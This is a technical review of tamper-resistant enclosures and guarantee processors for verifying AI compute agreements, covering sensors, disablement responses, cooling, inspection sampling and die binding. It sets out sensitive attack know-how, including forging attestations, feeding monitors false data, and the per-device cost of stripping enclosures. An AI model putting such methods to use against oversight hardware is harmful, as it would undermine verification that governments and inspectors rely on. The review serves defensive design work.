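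Few products reach level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale in April 2025, all from IBM and Private Machines. One Private Machines product, the ENFORCER SRX1, is a server rather than a card. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a software company's page about a partner, calls it the first cloud-ready server certified at level 4, under the standard's previous version, FIPS 140-2. A certified enclosure can therefore be as large as a server, though that is still much smaller than a rack. Certification of an ordinary server doesn't show whether the same enclosure could remove the heat of several accelerators.

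According to Petrie and Aarne, nobody has publicly broken either maker's current devices. In the best-known attack on an older IBM coprocessor, researchers at Cambridge extracted keys from the IBM 4758 in 2001 through flaws in its software commands, without touching the enclosure. A guarantee processor will need a more elaborate command interface than a bank's HSM, because it has to accept new rules and inspect unfamiliar workloads.

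The certificate also concerns secrets. A level 4 module passes if its keys are gone before an attacker can reach them, whether or not the rest of the hardware still works. For an accelerator, it matters greatly whether the hardware still works, because the stolen chip may be worth more to its owner than anything stored on it. Petrie and colleagues suggest modifying the certification process for flexHEG devices. The modified process would presumably have to test whether the die can still compute after the enclosure has detected an intrusion.

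### A wall that contains the key

An enclosure does not need a battery if its key comes from its wall. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a secret key derived from random physical variation in an object. Manufacturers usually derive one from a memory chip, but Petrie and Aarne suggest using the mesh in the enclosure wall, since no two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties.

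Immler and colleagues built a batteryless envelope on this principle for embedded electronics. When the power comes on, a circuit inside checks the mesh for broken or shorted tracks. It then measures capacitances across the mesh and converts them into a key that decrypts the enclosed device's firmware. While the power is off, the key exists only as a physical property of the envelope. If somebody drills through the envelope during that time, the capacitances change, so the circuit derives the wrong key and the firmware stays encrypted.

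This would suit accelerators in transit or storage, when batteries can run down. It suits a running machine less well, because deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne therefore see a need to combine it with active sensors against faster attacks. The key is also exposed while the circuit uses it, since it travels along wires and sits in registers that an attacker might read with fine probes or a laser. Some PUFs can generate many different keys, which avoids using the same one repeatedly, but stored data needs the same key every time. The better defence is to place those wires where nobody can reach them without first damaging the mesh.

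Size is another limit. Immler and colleagues built their envelope for a small device. A mesh around a tray or rack would be much larger, and its readings would have to stay the same while the temperature of the chips next to it rises and falls with the workload. Error correction can correct for some drift in the readings, but the more change it tolerates, the more damage an attacker can do to the mesh without altering the key.

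A wall PUF would stop an accelerator from running after a break-in only if the accelerator needs something that the lost key decrypts. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the firmware, or settings tuned for the accelerator. But many accelerators run the same firmware, so an owner who obtained one unencrypted copy could use it on every such device cut from its enclosure. A single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak one.

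### Radio waves and a rotating mesh

A mesh has to cover every side, which is awkward for a server with vents and cables. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat et al., 2021) describes a system that monitors the space inside the case instead. One antenna sends out a signal, and another receives it after it has reflected off the walls and components, which gives a fingerprint of the interior. Opening the case or inserting a tool changes the reflections, and a large enough deviation from the reference fingerprint raises an alarm.

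The method is appealing because one small radio can cover the interior of a whole server, so nobody has to wrap the server in film. It might also cover a tray of accelerators, though a rack divided by metal trays would probably need a radio in each compartment. Petrie and Aarne point out that the experiments have tested detection only with metallic probes. Glass and plastic generally disturb radio waves less than metal does, so tools made of them may be harder to detect. The interior also changes in normal use, as fans turn and parts warm up. The alarm threshold has to tolerate these changes, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance.

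Götte and Scheuermann proposed an inertial hardware security module (HSM), which spins the mesh around the module at high speed. An attacker cannot easily drill into a moving wall or solder a bypass onto it, and a motion sensor on the rotor detects attempts to slow it. The mesh can therefore be much coarser than a stationary one, and they built a prototype from ordinary circuit boards. The mesh can also have gaps that let cooling air through.

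However, every connection to the outside has to run along the axis of rotation. This is manageable for a power lead and a network cable, but a tray of accelerators also needs coolant pipes and bundles of fast links, and a spinning cage the size of a rack looks impractical. The rotor must also keep turning whenever the device needs protection, including during shipping, and its bearings will wear out.

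### Seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors have long used a simpler approach, which is to seal a container and check later whether anybody has opened it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's metal cap seals, for example, have random marks on the inside that inspectors record in advance and compare when they return. An attacker who replaces the seal has to reproduce those marks, which is the same idea as a PUF except that a person does the checking.

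Seals can cover almost any volume. The same kind of unpowered seal could close a server lid, a rack door or the entrance to a room. Petrie and Aarne think safeguards techniques would be fairly simple to adapt to data centres, which usually have continuous video surveillance already. The 2024 interim report suggests that a manufacturer could treat finished H100s to make tampering evident.

A seal protects only the opening it closes, so inspectors also have to check the walls for cuts and repairs, and they learn nothing until they visit. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some seal designs from the Cold War, but doubt that anyone could do so on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection. If an inspector has only a 1% chance of noticing each forged seal, an owner who opens one enclosure has a 99% chance of escaping detection, which falls to 0.99^1,000,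 or about 0.004%, for 1,000 enclosures.

That calculation assumes the inspector checks all 1,000 and the forger's mistakes are independent. If the forger has found a method that leaves no trace, they can use it 1,000 times with no more risk than using it once. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend layering different kinds of protection, so that one discovery does not defeat them all.

### What an alarm sets off

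Erasing keys is the standard response to entry and the easiest to build. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the keys in protected registers that depend on battery power, as level 4 modules do. This nearly solves the problem for a bank, because erasure leaves only a cheap card with nothing on it. An accelerator that loses its keys can no longer decrypt models from other sealed devices, but the chip itself is valuable and may still work.

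Other people also need to know about the alarm so that they stop trusting the compromised device. An alarm message would be unreliable because the owner could cut the cable first. Petrie and Aarne suggest instead that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal and that inspectors investigate any device that misses one. The signal would have to be signed and different each time, or the owner could record an old one and replay it. A missed signal can also have many innocent causes, such as power cuts, network faults and breakdowns, so it works best as a reason to send an inspector.

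Against an overt adversary, the response has to disable the accelerator itself. Petrie and colleagues favour one-time programmable memory for this. Designers would spread thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, throughout the GPU. Components such as the multiplication circuits would be altered to stop working once the antifuses are set. Nearby capacitors would supply the energy, so the response would still work if the attacker cut the power.

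Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether someone with the right equipment could repair antifuses quickly enough to restore chips in bulk. Even if nobody can, the method requires changes throughout the compute die, so it can't be used on existing hardware or on an accelerator whose maker won't cooperate. If the die lacks these antifuse circuits, the enclosure could instead damage the chip physically, which is easier to retrofit but can introduce safety hazards.

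### Disablement by mistake or as sabotage

A system that can permanently disable an accelerator may do so when nobody has attacked it. The interim report calls for a tolerable rate of false alarms and a response that nobody can trigger maliciously at scale. It gives no figure for the rate and leaves that to sensor calibration.

The false-alarm rate would need to be very low. Suppose that each enclosure has 20 sensors, that any one of them can trigger disablement, and that each gives a false alarm once in 10,000 years on average. About 0.2% of enclosures would then disable their contents by mistake each year, or about 200 in a fleet of 100,000. Requiring alarms from two sensors would prevent nearly all of these accidents, provided the faults were independent, but an attacker could then succeed by silencing all the sensors except one. The advice to let each sensor trigger the response independently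 avoids this weakness but leads to more false alarms.

Many faults have a shared cause. When a cooling system fails, every enclosure in the hall heats up at once. A bad batch of batteries could disable a whole shipment in a warehouse if losing power counts as an attack. A false alarm also does more damage in a larger enclosure, because it disables everything inside.

Sabotage is the more political worry, because whoever stole or controlled a remote command for disabling accelerators could shut down a country's AI industry within hours. One safeguard is to let only sensors inside the enclosure trigger disablement, so that no message from the network, the manufacturer or a government can do so. The flexHEG design is close to this approach, because Petrie and Aarne intend the guarantee processor and the enclosure to function separately. A flaw in the processor's software, or a malicious update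 to it, would therefore not reach the disablement circuit.

A self-contained trigger protects well against remote attacks but only partly against sabotage. It responds to heat, voltage and vibration if its sensors measure them, and a saboteur who controls the building's cooling or power can produce some of these without entering an enclosure. A manufacturer could also build in a hidden way to set off the sensors. Nobody can cancel a false alarm from outside, because a channel for doing so would also let the owner suppress a genuine one.

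A graduated response would limit the harm from false alarms. A device could respond to heat or a power failure, which have common innocent causes, by erasing its keys and leaving the hardware intact. It could permanently disable the hardware only if there was direct evidence of entry, such as a broken mesh. The nShield Connect already has something like the milder stage. After a false alarm, its owners reset the box to its factory state and restore its keys from a backup, with approval from several administrator-card holders. A guarantee processor should not have a backup of its signing key, because someone could use a copy outside the enclosure to sign false claims. Instead, an inspector could visit to examine the device and register a new key, so a false alarm would lead to only some lost computing time beyond the visit.

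If the agreement only requires detecting cheating, this milder response may be enough, and the objections to disablement mostly no longer apply. But those objections are hard to avoid if the enclosure must also stop an owner who has openly abandoned the agreement.

### Getting 1,200 watts through the wall

The sensors work best in a closed box, but an accelerator needs a path for heat. One Nvidia B200 continuously produces 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne, about as much as a small electric heater. Most existing data centres blow air over their chips. The NVL72 rack instead uses direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which coolant flows through a cold plate, a metal block pressed against each chip package. Liquid cooling allows thinner trays and shorter cables, so an enclosure that required air cooling would make the machine larger and slow communication between its chips.

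The barrier can go either between the chip and the cold plate or around both. Putting it underneath the cold plate is attractive because the cooling system stays outside, where technicians can service it. All the heat then has to pass through the barrier. Petrie and colleagues estimate the effect with the standard formula for conduction:

temperature difference = (watts per square metre × thickness) / thermal conductivity

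For 700 watts leaving a die of 820 square millimetres through 2 centimetres of copper, the difference comes to about 42 °C. If the outside of the copper stayed at 20 °C, the die would reach 62 °C, which is acceptable. The B200 gives off more heat but spreads it over two dies, with a combined area of roughly 1,600 square millimetres. The same formula gives these approximate results for it:

| Barrier between a B200 and its cold plate | Thermal conductivity (watts per metre per °C) | Temperature difference |
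|---|---|---|
| Copper, 20 mm | 401 | 37 °C |
| Copper, 1 mm | 401 | 2 °C |
| Alumina ceramic, 0.5 mm | 25 | 15 °C |
| Plastic film, 0.1 mm | 0.2 | 375 °C |

The formula leaves out heat that spreads sideways, which would improve cooling, and the resistance where two surfaces meet, which would worsen it. Despite these omissions, the last row rules out putting the flexible film that carries a conventional mesh between a modern accelerator and its cold plate, even if the film is only as thick as a sheet of paper. Plain copper conducts heat well enough but contains no sensor. Tracks embedded in a thin ceramic layer might work, since ceramic insulates them electrically while letting heat through, but the cooling system would have to make up for every degree the barrier adds.

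If the barrier also surrounds the cold plate, the heat can leave in a moving fluid, and the opening for that fluid becomes the weak point. Air needs a large opening. Removing 1,200 watts with air that warms by 15 °C takes about 66 litres a second, which at 2 metres a second requires an opening of about 330 square centimetres for each chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the opening with metallised foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio inside would sense the foam's exact shape, so boring through it would change the fingerprint. Because the foam also obstructs the air, the interim report assumes air at high pressure. More powerful fans would use more electricity and make more noise.

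Water can carry the same heat with much less flow. About 20 millilitres a second is enough for the same rise in temperature, and at 1 metre a second that flow fits through a tube 5 millimetres wide. The simplest liquid design runs the coolant tubes straight through the enclosure wall. Petrie and Aarne would consider putting a porous protective layer, similar to the foam, inside the tubes. This layer could clog, so operators would need cleaner coolant or an easy way to clear the tubes without opening the enclosure.

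A closed loop cools the enclosure without an opening that a tool could fit through. Coolant circulates inside the enclosure and passes its heat through a metal wall to a second stream of liquid outside. This wall can be much larger than the face of a chip, which keeps the temperature difference across it small. The disadvantage is that the sealed side needs its own pump, and a technician has to break the seal to fix a failed pump or a leaking joint.

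For hardware that already uses liquid cooling, tubes through the wall look easiest to fit, and the closed loop looks more secure. Both work much the same way whichever chip is under the cold plate. A barrier directly on the chip has to match the shape, height and heat output of each package, so designers would have to redesign it for every new accelerator. Petrie and colleagues thought secure enclosures could probably handle the heat, but said specific designs still needed thermal calculations.

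### What TamperSec claims

The start-up TamperSec set out to make such an enclosure. *Cofounder*, an early recruitment notice, describes secure enclosures "wrapped around AI chips". In a later job advertisement, which lists Jonathan Happel as the founder, TamperSec claims that its product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips" and so stops attackers from stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms. This round of hiring dates to March 2025, based on the deadline in *Business Development Lead*, TamperSec's notice for one of the advertised jobs.

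TamperSec's job advertisements give some idea of the design. The company wanted an electronic engineer to develop sensor layers, networks of conductive tracks and shielding, and to test them under heat and electromagnetic interference. A second engineer would write the firmware that measures their electrical properties. This sounds like the mesh in a bank's HSM, adapted to AI hardware. The advertisements don't specify how large a volume the enclosure covers, how it lets heat out or what happens when it detects an intrusion, and they include no test results to support the claim about nanometres.

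*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among proposed solutions and cites Happel. The citation appears to refer to TamperSec's website, so it is evidence that the company was known in the field but not that its enclosure works.

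## Who would attack the enclosure, where, and at what cost per device

According to Petrie and Aarne, a state could probably break into the best secure enclosures available today. They find it difficult to estimate the cost of breaking into each additional device, which matters because secretly training a large model would take many devices.

Suppose a state owns a site with 100,000 accelerators, each sealed in its own enclosure with a guarantee processor. The state has signed an agreement that caps the size of training runs, but it wants to use some of the accelerators without checks. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) assumes a price of $4 million for a rack of 72 GPUs. At that price, the site's hardware cost about $5.6 billion, or $56,000 per accelerator.

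### Before and after the state withdraws

The threat models in Petrie and Aarne's appendix differ mainly in how many people the attacker can involve. A company evading domestic rules would tell only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, one of the larger known cases of this kind, involved dozens. Such a company might alter a small number of devices and report them lost if an inspector asked for them. A state secretly breaking a treaty could use hundreds of specialists. Once it had openly withdrawn, it would no longer need secrecy and could use thousands.

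*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop with hardware-security researchers, also describes a milder opponent who spends little on attacks and is keen to avoid discovery. Many commercial cloud companies probably belong in this group, and a fairly simple enclosure might be enough against them.

The state in the example could be a covert adversary first and an overt one later. While inspectors still visit, it can study a few enclosures in secret. After it withdraws, it can apply what it has learned to the whole site. If it can buy the same enclosure elsewhere, it may not have to touch its own devices until then.

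### What the state could want from a device

One aim of an owner who attacks the enclosure is to extract the guarantee processor's signing key. The owner could then fake location checks and sign claims about work that the sealed accelerator never did.

The owner could also leave the key alone and feed the processor false data. The processor would then work as designed but sign a false claim. The owner has to keep this up for months, and the false readings have to agree with one another, so Petrie and Aarne recommend measuring several things independently, such as network traffic, memory and power. They also suggest running improved detection software on old logs, so that methods not yet invented could later expose a covert owner.

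False claims can also come from software flaws, in the firmware or in the program that sorts permitted workloads from forbidden ones. Reusing such a flaw on all 100,000 devices costs almost nothing and leaves the seals intact. The remedy is a software update, since a stronger enclosure would make no difference.

The state may instead want to free the accelerators and use them openly. It then needs thousands of working chips, but no key or false claim. If nothing binds the dies to their enclosures, most of the work is cutting the enclosures open. The attack is expensive only if opening an enclosure also disables the die, because the state then has to defeat that response on each device.

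### Shared keys and separate keys

A manufacturer could reduce its record-keeping by giving every guarantee processor the same signing key. But if the state extracted that key from one device, it could forge claims from any device at the site, and inspectors could not tell the forged claims from genuine ones. If inspectors learned that the key had been copied, they would have to stop trusting all 100,000 devices.

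Other shared secrets carry the same risk, including the common firmware and the session keys of a cluster. Some are kept off site. Petrie and Aarne list theft of the keys that authorise devices among the possible attacks. If the accelerators need licences to run, anyone who holds the key that signs the licences can license every accelerator at the site without opening anything.

If each device has its own key, stealing one key gives the state one false identity. Inspectors who discover the theft can revoke that key and keep trusting the other 99,999 devices. To forge claims for 1,000 accelerators, the state has to extract 1,000 keys, so the cost per device is what matters.

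Giving each device its own key reduces the danger of a single theft but doesn't eliminate it. In the flexHEG counting method, each device passes on its data with a log of the computation used to produce it. With one stolen key, the state could make a heavily trained model appear to have taken very little computation, and every device that received the model would repeat the error in its own log. Inspectors who found the theft would have to suspect everything that had passed through the compromised device.

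### From the factory to the repair bench

The first opportunity to attack comes during fabrication, because a state that joins an agreement may help design or make the devices and could plant a flaw in them.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest checking randomly chosen chips for such flaws by stripping them layer by layer and comparing images of the layers with the agreed design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Inspectors could save time by examining only the security circuits, or by stripping many copies of the chip to different depths at once, though this destroys more chips. A small guarantee processor is much easier to examine this way than an accelerator. The designer may also keep copies of any keys it generates, so Baker and colleagues call for a secure way to generate keys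 and a way to revoke the designer's usual authority to sign firmware.

During assembly, the accelerators are exposed because nobody has sealed them yet. If the state can divert 1,000 of them at this point, it has no enclosures to defeat. The defence is careful accounting, and Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction, using inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to forge. Inspectors also need a reliable register of the devices' public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors manufacturing publish its own table of keys, so that outsiders can compare them. A device that one party had invented would be missing from the others' tables.

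In transit, a device may spend weeks without mains power, a network connection or camera surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering its sensors throughout the journey, which they compare to refrigerating perishable goods. Inspectors can check each device's seal and identity when it arrives, before it joins a cluster. They should revoke the key of any device that goes missing, and the agreement could limit how many devices may go missing before the losses count as a violation.

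Operation is the longest stage, and during it the state controls the building, the network and most of the software. The security features of ordinary servers cannot replace an enclosure at this stage. In 2025 researchers defeated server-grade confidential computing through physical access to the memory bus, a kind of access the makers had excluded from their threat model. Therefore, if a check relies on a server's CPU, the enclosure has to protect the CPU and its memory as well as the accelerator.

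People are another safeguard during operation, because a secret programme at the site needs technicians, managers and engineers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work as separate layers of verification, but acknowledge that how well whistleblowing works depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty.

Repair gives the state a legitimate reason to open enclosures. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 54 interruptions a day. If one in ten required a technician to open an enclosure, there would be about 2,000 openings a year, enough to hide the alteration of 1,000 devices.

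Petrie and Aarne want access procedures that prevent anyone from disguising tampering as maintenance. An inspector could attend each repair, or technicians could replace the whole sealed unit and send it to a workshop that both sides supervise. Replacing units is more practical at 2,000 openings a year, but the site would need spares, and inspectors would have to count those too.

A strong defence at one stage does little if another is weak. Baker and colleagues observe that, in verification generally, a cheating owner will choose whichever part carries the lowest risk of detection. For example, an excellent enclosure will not stop a state that can obtain unsealed accelerators from the assembly line.

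### How many devices inspectors must take apart

MIRI describes several levels of inspection. A visual check is quick enough to cover most of a site. Opening a server interrupts its work but can expose undeclared parts. X-rays let inspectors compare a component with one known to be sound. The most thorough method is to take a device apart destructively, preferably in the inspectors' own laboratory, where they have no time limit.

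Inspectors can take only a small sample apart, so they choose it at random. If the state has altered a fraction *p* of its devices and the inspectors examine *n*, the probability that they find at least one altered device follows the same rule as for devices compromised during manufacture:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the state has altered 1% of its devices and inspectors take 300 apart, the chance that they miss every altered one is 0.99^300, or about 5%. They therefore find at least one with about 95% probability. Smaller violations are much harder to find:

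| Altered devices out of 100,000 | Chance that 300 teardowns find at least one | Teardowns for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | more than 25,000 |
| 100 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 95% | about 300 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | about 30 |

Destroying 300 accelerators would cost about $17 million, or 0.3% of the site's value, which seems affordable for an important treaty, at least once a year. Regular inspections also catch smaller violations over time. If the state keeps 100 altered devices in use and inspectors take apart 300 devices every three months, they have about a 97% chance of finding at least one altered device over three years.

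These figures assume that an inspector who takes an altered device apart always notices the alteration. If inspectors recognise only one alteration in ten, the chance of catching the state with 1,000 altered devices falls from 95% to 26%. MIRI is unsure whether destructive teardowns favour the inspector or the attacker, and its view that a capable agency would do much to deter cheating is only an intuition. The state's uncertainty about what inspectors would miss may help deter it.

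The sample also has to consist of separate devices. A larger enclosure may be easier to build, but it makes random teardowns far less effective. Suppose that each enclosure surrounds a rack of 72 accelerators and the state puts its 1,000 altered accelerators in 14 of the site's 1,389 racks. Inspectors who take ten racks apart destroy 720 accelerators, worth $40 million, but have only a 10% chance of choosing an altered rack. To reach 95%, they would need to take apart nearly 300 racks, at a cost of more than $1 billion.

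A single discovery is enough to end a covert adversary's scheme. MIRI points out that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where a single successful attack defeats the defender. Suppose the state gains *G* if it escapes detection and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability *P*. Cheating is worthwhile on average only if (1 − *P*) × *G* is greater than *P* × *L*. Inspections therefore deter the alteration of 1,000 devices much better than the alteration of 100. The gain has to be more than 19 times the loss at the 95% chance of detection for 1,000 devices, but only about a third of the loss at the 26% chance for 100.

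Once the state has openly withdrawn, inspections no longer expose it to *L*. Inspectors would learn nothing new by finding an altered device, and the state would probably not let them in, so planning to inspect a larger sample would not help. The only remaining obstacle is the physical difficulty of freeing the accelerators.

### Whether a state would win anyway

The state would probably find a way to defeat the enclosure, because it holds the devices and can practise on as many as it likes. An expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever security researchers had got hold of a hardware security module, they had broken its guarantees. That is one person's recollection, and no public attack has defeated the best current enclosures, but states have far more money and equipment than academics. O'Gara and colleagues add that some instruments for examining and altering chips are becoming cheaper.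 They also mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those cards had no tamper response, but reworking accelerators in bulk seems to be an ordinary manufacturing task once somebody has found a method.

The reply is that finding a method once is different from applying it 100,000 times. Petrie and Aarne say that the feasibility of a large-scale hardware attack depends on its success rate, the available equipment, and the time and money that each device takes. A simple model combines these costs:

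cost per freed accelerator = F/n + (c + (1 − s) × v) / s

Here *F* is the cost of developing the method, *n* the number of accelerators freed, *c* the cost of each attempt, *s* the success rate and *v* the value of an accelerator destroyed in a failed attempt. No published figures exist for an enclosure around AI hardware, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose development costs $100 million, each attempt costs $5,000, four attempts in five succeed, and a destroyed accelerator costs $56,000 to replace. Freeing 1,000 accelerators would then cost about $120,000 each, more than twice the price of new ones. Freeing 80,000 would cost about $21,500 each.

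The reply about scale is therefore convincing for a state acting covertly, which cannot alter many devices without a high risk of discovery and has to spread the development cost over a few. It is weaker for one acting openly. If the sealed accelerators would stop working anyway when their licences expired, the state loses nothing when an attempt destroys one. With *v* at zero, the cost of freeing 80,000 accelerators falls to about $7,500 each, which a state that can't buy replacements would readily pay.

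Time may be a greater obstacle than money. If one workstation can process one device a day, 100 workstations would need 1,000 days to process the site's 100,000 devices, by which time newer accelerators would have overtaken much of the hardware. With 1,000 workstations, the work would take 100 days. How many workstations the state can run depends on whether the attack requires rare instruments and skilled operators or ordinary tools that it can buy in quantity. Even a 100-day delay would give other states some time to respond.

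Petrie and Aarne accept that an enclosure won't stop everyone, and consider it secure enough if circumventing it costs more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances. They compare it to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they think made secret violations harder without perfect verification. The comparison is not reassuring, because the convention has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

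Variety in the hardware could also slow an attacker. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if designs differ, a successful attack on one works on only a fraction of all chips, and that if each new generation repairs the flaws of the last, attackers have to start again every two or three years. This advantage conflicts with the hope for a single board-level design that suits every accelerator, because the more kinds of hardware share the same enclosure and guarantee processor, the more devices a state can free from their restrictions with one method.

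## Tying a compute die without its own security to the board

A compute die that holds no key and checks no signature will run on any board that supplies power, a clock signal and ordinary firmware. A guarantee processor's guarantees therefore apply to the die only while the two stay together. Petrie and Aarne warn that retrofitted parts may be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator than parts its maker builds in, and they suggest retrofitting an enclosure to defend against this.

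Besides freeing the die for open use, an owner could swap it for a weaker accelerator and use the original elsewhere. The guarantee processor would stay in place with its key intact, so its signatures would still be genuine, but they would describe the wrong hardware. Some binding methods can reveal that a die has been swapped but do nothing to stop a freed die from working.

### Graphcore's trusted extensions

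Engineers at Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore split the security of an AI accelerator between its die and its board. The accelerator, Graphcore's GC200, is not a GPU; the company calls it an intelligence processing unit (IPU). *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the security features they added, called IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX). ITX is meant to let several organisations train a model together on a cloud company's IPU without revealing the data or the model to that company. As in the flexHEG design, the possible attacker is whoever runs the server, but ITX protects customers' secrets and does not restrict the owner.

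The engineers gave the die a trusted mode that blocks the server's access to the chip's settings and memory until a reset has wiped them. They also added four encryption engines between the PCIe connection and the cores. These additions take up less than 1% of the chip and leave its cores and memory system unchanged. The secret that identifies the device is in a separate chip on the board, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), which is based on a standard STMicroelectronics microcontroller. The CCU signs attestations and loads encryption keys into the engines. It communicates with the die through another microcontroller, which starts up the IPU.

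Customers encrypt their programs and data with AES-256-GCM before uploading them. The data travels in frames of at most one kilobyte, each with a 16-byte unique number and a 16-byte authentication code, which take up about 3% of a full frame. The engines decrypt frames as they enter the die and encrypt results as they leave. Each engine handles 16 gigabytes a second, and two in each direction keep up with the PCIe connection. A GPU would need far more encryption because its working data travels between separate memory chips and the die, while the IPU keeps its working data in about 900 megabytes of memory on the die.

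Vaswani and colleagues measured the overhead by training image classifiers of three sizes on a development board. Protection added 3% to the running time of the largest model and 58% to that of the smallest. Most of this overhead is a fixed delay per job. The largest model took 1,089 seconds without protection and 1,123 with it. The published speeds for the smallest imply about 58 and 92 seconds, so protection added about 34 seconds in both cases. Starting and ending the protected session caused 96% of the overhead, and encryption during the run caused only 4%. Half a minute is negligible in a training run that lasts weeks. However, the test used a single IPU, so it did not measure the overhead of protecting traffic between accelerators, which ITX leaves unencrypted.

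The weak point is the wiring between the chips, where Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with physical access could read the encryption keys on their way to the die. They used a separate CCU because of constraints on the prototype. For a later generation, they propose moving its functions onto the die and encrypting the links between IPUs. An enclosure around the whole board could protect the same wires without changing the silicon.

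Even with secure wiring, ITX would not bind the accelerator to its board. A reset returns the IPU to its normal mode, in which it runs programs without the CCU's approval. An owner who removed the CCU would lose access to the customers' secrets but keep a working accelerator. Graphcore could have made the trusted mode permanent, for instance with a fuse, but the die would still have been unable to check that its commands came from a genuine CCU, so the owner could have built a substitute.

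The IPU's compiler would help with visibility because it fixes the calculations and data transfers in advance, and the CCU signs a fingerprint of the job that covers the compiled program. A guarantee processor could therefore work out the operations in each training step from the program itself. The prototype didn't yet check that the decrypted program matched its fingerprint. GPUs are harder to check this way because the server's software stays in control while the job runs.

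### From the factory to the end of the project

Vaswani and colleagues assume that an attacker controls every stage of manufacturing after the finished design goes to the factory. When the CCU first starts, it generates its own secret at random and permanently blocks later firmware from reading it, so even the manufacturer has no copy. Someone at the assembly plant could still fit a CCU with malicious firmware. For production, Vaswani and colleagues propose putting a second secret into the start-up code of each batch of CCUs. A tester would challenge every finished board to prove its CCU had the batch secret, and the manufacturer would certify only boards that passed. An attacker who obtained the batch secret could pass off false CCUs as part of that batch, but only until the batch's production date, when its certificate expires.

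This procedure authenticates the CCU but not the die wired to it, because the die has no key to prove its identity.

ITX does not seem to have become a product. Vaswani and colleagues described it as experimental and said that significant work remained before production. Four of the twelve researchers had left Microsoft or Graphcore by the time the paper appeared, and the Japanese group SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's confidential computing, mentions ITX only as earlier research on other accelerators, and says that the designers of those accelerators generally have more freedom to customise the hardware. Nvidia put the root of trust for its Hopper GPUs inside the chip package.

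### What SPDM and DICE need from the die

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is one of two industry standards that let devices from different makers identify themselves in a common way. It defines the messages a server uses to request a device's certificate and signed measurements of its firmware, and it can also set up an encrypted connection. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) reports that new accelerators support SPDM.

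The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which ITX uses in modified form, is a method of deriving a device's keys. When the device starts, a small piece of fixed code combines the device's secret with a fingerprint of the next piece of firmware. It passes the result to that firmware and hides the original secret. Changing the firmware changes the result and therefore the signing keys, so altered firmware can't sign with the old keys.

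Both standards require the responding device to hold a secret. A compute die without one cannot use either standard, and a chip on the board that responds on its behalf proves only that chip's own identity. An inspector who learns that a card supports SPDM therefore still needs to know which chip holds the key.

### Four ways to bind the die

If a compute die has no key, designers can try to tie it to the board with a seal, with data it needs to run, with measurements of its physical properties, or by placing it behind an interlock.

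| Binding | What the die must supply | What a single leak of firmware undoes | Would it expose a swapped die? | Would it stop a freed die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Nothing | Nothing | Yes, if inspectors notice the broken seal | Only if the enclosure destroys the die |
| Functional, through firmware | A need to load firmware at every start | The binding of every die of that model | No, because dies of one model share firmware | Yes, until the firmware leaks |
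| Functional, through calibration | A need for settings that differ from die to die | Little, unless the firmware includes the tuning procedure | Probably, because the wrong die would work badly | Only if the owner cannot recalibrate it |
| By measurement | Stable differences from other dies | Nothing | Yes, if the owner cannot imitate the measurements | No |
| By position | No usable connection that avoids the interlock | Nothing | Only while the enclosure is intact | No |

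Physical binding requires the least from the die. The manufacturer puts the die and the guarantee processor behind one seal, so removing either breaks it. The seal can be an envelope that loses its key when someone drills through it. If the owner is willing to tamper openly, however, the enclosure has to destroy the die, and Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to do this without changing the silicon. Capacitors that charge during normal operation could release a damaging surge into the chip, or a small electrical pulse could ignite a layer of nanothermite, which burns with intense heat, on the chip's surface. They consider nanothermite the more experimental option, and a data-centre operator might reasonably refuse to have thousands of small incendiary devices in the building.

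In functional binding, the die depends on something that only the guarantee processor can release, such as its firmware. One leaked copy of the firmware would defeat the binding on every die of that model, and an owner could make that copy without the manufacturer's help. If the die has no decryption hardware, the firmware crosses the board unencrypted at every start, and the owner can record it with a probe on the wires. It is also too late to withhold firmware from most hardware already in use, because customers have copies.

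Calibration data is a better secret because each die needs its own, so an owner who steals one set of values unlocks only one die. Petrie and Aarne observe that an attacker could also acquire the tuning procedure, which would work on all of them. The attacker would still have to run it on each die. Digital chips also depend less on fine tuning. An owner without the factory settings might choose a lower clock speed and a cautious voltage, and accept a slower accelerator.

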